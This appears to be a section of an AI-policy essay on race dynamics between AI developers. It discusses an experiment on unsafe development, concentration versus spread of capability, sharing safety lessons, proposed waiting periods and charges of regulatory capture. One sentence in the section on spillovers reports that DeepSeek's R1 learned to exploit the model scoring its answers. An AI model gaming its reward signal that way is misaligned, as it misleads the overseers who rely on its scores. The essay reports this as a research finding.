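Direct evidence on how people behave in such races is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a two-player game. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

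The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as people facing 60%, and players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In further analysis, the researchers found that players copied their opponents. In the fullest version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one.

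The evidence is weaker for the cause named in the paper's title, falling behind. When both players had just played safe, being further ahead reduced unsafe choices, but this result was barely statistically significant and disappeared in a version that left out players' first moves. When a player had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the estimates link a bigger lead to slightly more risk-taking. The setback in the experiment also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. The experiment is decent evidence that unsafe behavior spreads between rivals, but it doesn't show that a secure leader will be careful.

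### The case for a few developers

Concentration has two safety advantages if the leader chooses to use them. A large lead gives it time to test, and a few developers can reach and monitor an agreement more easily than many. Whether the leader takes that time also depends on what followers do. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies when states deploy a technology before they have learned to reduce its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. The paper contrasts this with highly adversarial rivals, so a leader can't assume that being ahead will keep everyone else cautious.

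A secure leader may also use its time for purposes other than safety. In the price-war model, the leader raised its price steeply after its competitor left the market. Goldstein and Salib doubt that user data will give any AI developer that kind of market power, but a developer that owned most of the world's AI chips might gain it without user data. It could also refuse service to competitors, or use its best model for its own businesses and political aims. If no other developer were comparable, customers and governments would find it hard to refuse its terms.

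The secrecy that protects a lead also makes the leader harder to check, as with Anthropic's redactions from METR's report. If leaders have to hide their research methods to stay safely ahead, the public has to trust them or a few evaluators who have seen the details. A mistake at a single dominant developer would also reach almost every user, and nobody else would have an equally good, differently trained model to compare it with.

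### The case for many

When several developers have similar models, none of them can dictate terms, and customers can switch if one model fails. Anyone can study an open-weight model without its developer's permission. British and American government evaluators tested Chinese open-weight models and corrected exaggerated impressions of how close the models were to the frontier.

Access to the best models also matters to people defending computer systems. The organizations that got access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 had about five months to look for weaknesses with a tool that most attackers lacked, before an open-weight model could also build complete cyber exploits. Other defenders had to wait until attackers had something similar. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, every defender and every attacker would have had the tool. A lag of a few months helps only if the early users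 include those responsible for the most important systems and they fix what they find before attackers get a similar tool.

The danger of spreading AI capability grows with the number of people who could use it to do serious harm. If each user of a dangerous model independently has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a disaster with it, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1% with 10 users and 63% with 1,000. Most users don't want to harm anyone, so this calculation applies only to the few who might, but a developer that publishes a model's weights can't choose who downloads them or take them back. Willison quotes a July 2026 statement in which Anthropic warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks but said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

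Whether concentration or spread is more dangerous depends on the capability. Giving everyone a model that helps them write better software does little harm, but if everyone had a model that made a biological weapon much easier to build, even one person's misuse could do great harm. Concentration is most dangerous for capabilities that give their owner power over everyone else, such as running a very large automated workforce. A policy that treats all capabilities the same way will therefore get some cases wrong.

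### Lessons about safety as spillovers

Rivals give up less of their commercial lead by sharing what they learn about safety than by sharing what they learn about capability. In terms of the learning models, safety has its own spillover coefficient, and almost everyone gains if it is high. In the example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, if shared methods raised the speed of safety research from 50% to 80% of the top development speed, the risk at which both firms prefer restraint would fall from 5% a year to 2%.

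Labs may offset part of that gain by racing faster, because safer methods also make speed less dangerous. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs didn't change their speed. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. Sharing still reduces the risk, but by about a quarter less.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves researchers less time to study AI systems at each level of capability. Much safety research consists of evaluating the risks of existing systems, so researchers can't do all of it before those systems are built.

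Developers currently share these lessons in several incomplete ways. They publish some methods, and Anthropic passes technical signs of suspicious accounts to other developers and cloud companies. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York will require it within 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These reports go to governments, and a competitor may not get enough detail to avoid the same failure. The United States has also taken steps to set up an incident hotline with China, which Amodei approves of in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

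Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which competition spreads good practice. Anthropic publishes a safety method, others adopt it, and job candidates reward the companies that do. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the employers they turned down, and reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Amodei accepts that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

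Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is not worthwhile if even the best current practices are inadequate, because Anthropic's rivals copy its speed as well as its safety practices. Recruits may also praise whatever practice they think will please Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what attracts talent. Amodei's evidence is personal experience, and nobody seems to have measured how quickly safety methods spread between developers.

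Some lessons are hard to share for safety alone because they also help improve products. For example, DeepSeek found that R1 could learn to exploit the model that scored its answers, which is as useful to anyone who wants a better product as to anyone worried about AI gaming its instructions. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, propose using this overlap in a deal where the leader shares other technical discoveries if the follower agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the deal can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small.

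### From a letter to a waiting period

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that more than 1,300 people eventually signed, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories say competitive pressure makes companies and countries reluctant to slow down alone, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they are asking for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) similarly said that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

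The government's main response so far has been voluntary. On September 29, five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the labs develop AI. Gan expects it not to slow the race, since each lab still gains as much from being faster, although the audits could make the race less dangerous.

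Amodei's November essay goes further and calls for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company, and for government power to block dangerous training runs. It also proposes that a developer that finishes a significantly more capable frontier model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and that an expert agency be able to lengthen the wait. Anthropic has begun with 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) links this shorter wait to pressure from investors to keep up in the race.

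The wait slows research without stopping it, because a developer can keep using its previous model. Two forecasts suggest how much time it would buy:

| Wait | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

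The two middle columns are from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), and the last is from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). The two sources agree fairly well, but they aren't independent because both use models from the AI Futures Project. Some of the delays are longer than the wait because the wait applies to each new model in turn. Lifland calls it generous to assume that the wait would cover every small improvement. If it didn't, a developer might avoid the rule by making many small steps, none of which counts as significant.

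A four-month delay would help only a little if the danger is as great as in Gan's scenario. Near the speed at which Gan's three labs race, each month of delay removes about 0.083 from a total hazard of 1.39, so four months would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 65% at best. Amodei had argued in September for gaining "an extra year or two", but Gould and Bostock think the current proposals would not achieve that. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes the 14 days more harshly, comparing Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near a precipice who slows from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour.

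Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues. Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. A developer that can't pretrain could also put more effort into reinforcement learning instead. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss (a measure of how well a model predicts unseen text) but scored 127 and 149 on capability, mostly because of reinforcement learning.

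In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting research more directly. Developers would disclose how they use their computing power, an auditor would verify the figures, and capability research could use no more than 15% of the total. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year if it began in January 2027. Amodei prefers thresholds that stop a model from advancing until its safety catches up, which would reward developers for making models safer.

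### Who has to wait?

A wait of 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range, is long compared with the gaps between the leading closed developers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro held first place for 23 days before OpenAI overtook it. If only Google had followed the rule, OpenAI could have used its own, slightly better model in research 52 days before Google could use Gemini 3 Pro. The rule therefore has to cover every leading closed developer. It also has to cover their unreleased models, or the developer that hides its progress best will gain the most.

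The lead over open-weight models is longer. If the leader has to wait 75 days and an open-weight follower four months behind doesn't, the leader's head start in using a given level of AI for research falls from about 120 days to 45. With the 93-day lag Raschka measured in December, it would fall to 18 days. If the true lag is nearer the eight months CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the leader would still be more than five months ahead.

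Spillovers reduce the leader's risk from waiting, because a follower that depends on the leader's discoveries slows down when the leader does. In the earlier illustration of a follower that copies part of the leader's work, the gap settled at 12 months of progress at the old pace after the leader doubled its pace. If the wait reduced the leader to 1.5 times its old pace, the gap would settle at eight months. The follower would get closer but would not overtake the leader unless it could do research faster by itself than the leader could under the rule.

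Chinese developers are the hardest to include. Amodei wants both talks with China and tight controls on chip exports, and argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, so an agreement with China would probably be necessary. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. American developers could try a 60-to-90-day wait before any such agreement, but a slowdown of several years would be too long if their lead is only a few months.

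### Do pacing rules protect the leaders?

Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's plan has had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the company winning it decide the pace. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) accepts that the leading labs may be sincere but thinks a slowdown would also suit them by giving them time to work off the "overhangs" that rapid model progress creates.

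The charge fits some of the rules better than others. A waiting period that applies only to models at the frontier shortens the leader's head start without slowing a distant follower. One that binds everyone can preserve the existing ranking. When all developers move at half their former speed, a follower that was four months behind needs eight months to reach the point where the leader is today, and the leader can sell the best model for longer. Gan's common rule is much safer, but it is also the pace a cartel would choose, because by construction it maximizes the labs' joint profits and ignores what customers lose by waiting.

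Audits and licenses favor large companies through economies of scale. If complying with the rules cost $50 million a year, it would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue but almost half of Zhipu's 2025 revenue. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, describes the power to block training as close to a license to train. Exempting developers well behind the frontier would remove most of this burden, but it would also exempt open-weight models that reach dangerous abilities a few months after the leaders. A crackdown on distillation would help the leaders most clearly, because it directly lowers the spillover coefficient.

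OpenAI's leaders published an essay on the same day as Amodei's, calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and disclosed that they had paused training of OpenAI's most capable models in September. Parekh points out that they named no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. The leading companies could most easily turn limits to their own advantage if they set and enforced them themselves. Amodei's proposal at least gives the decision to a public agency, and would let states pass stricter laws and injured people sue.
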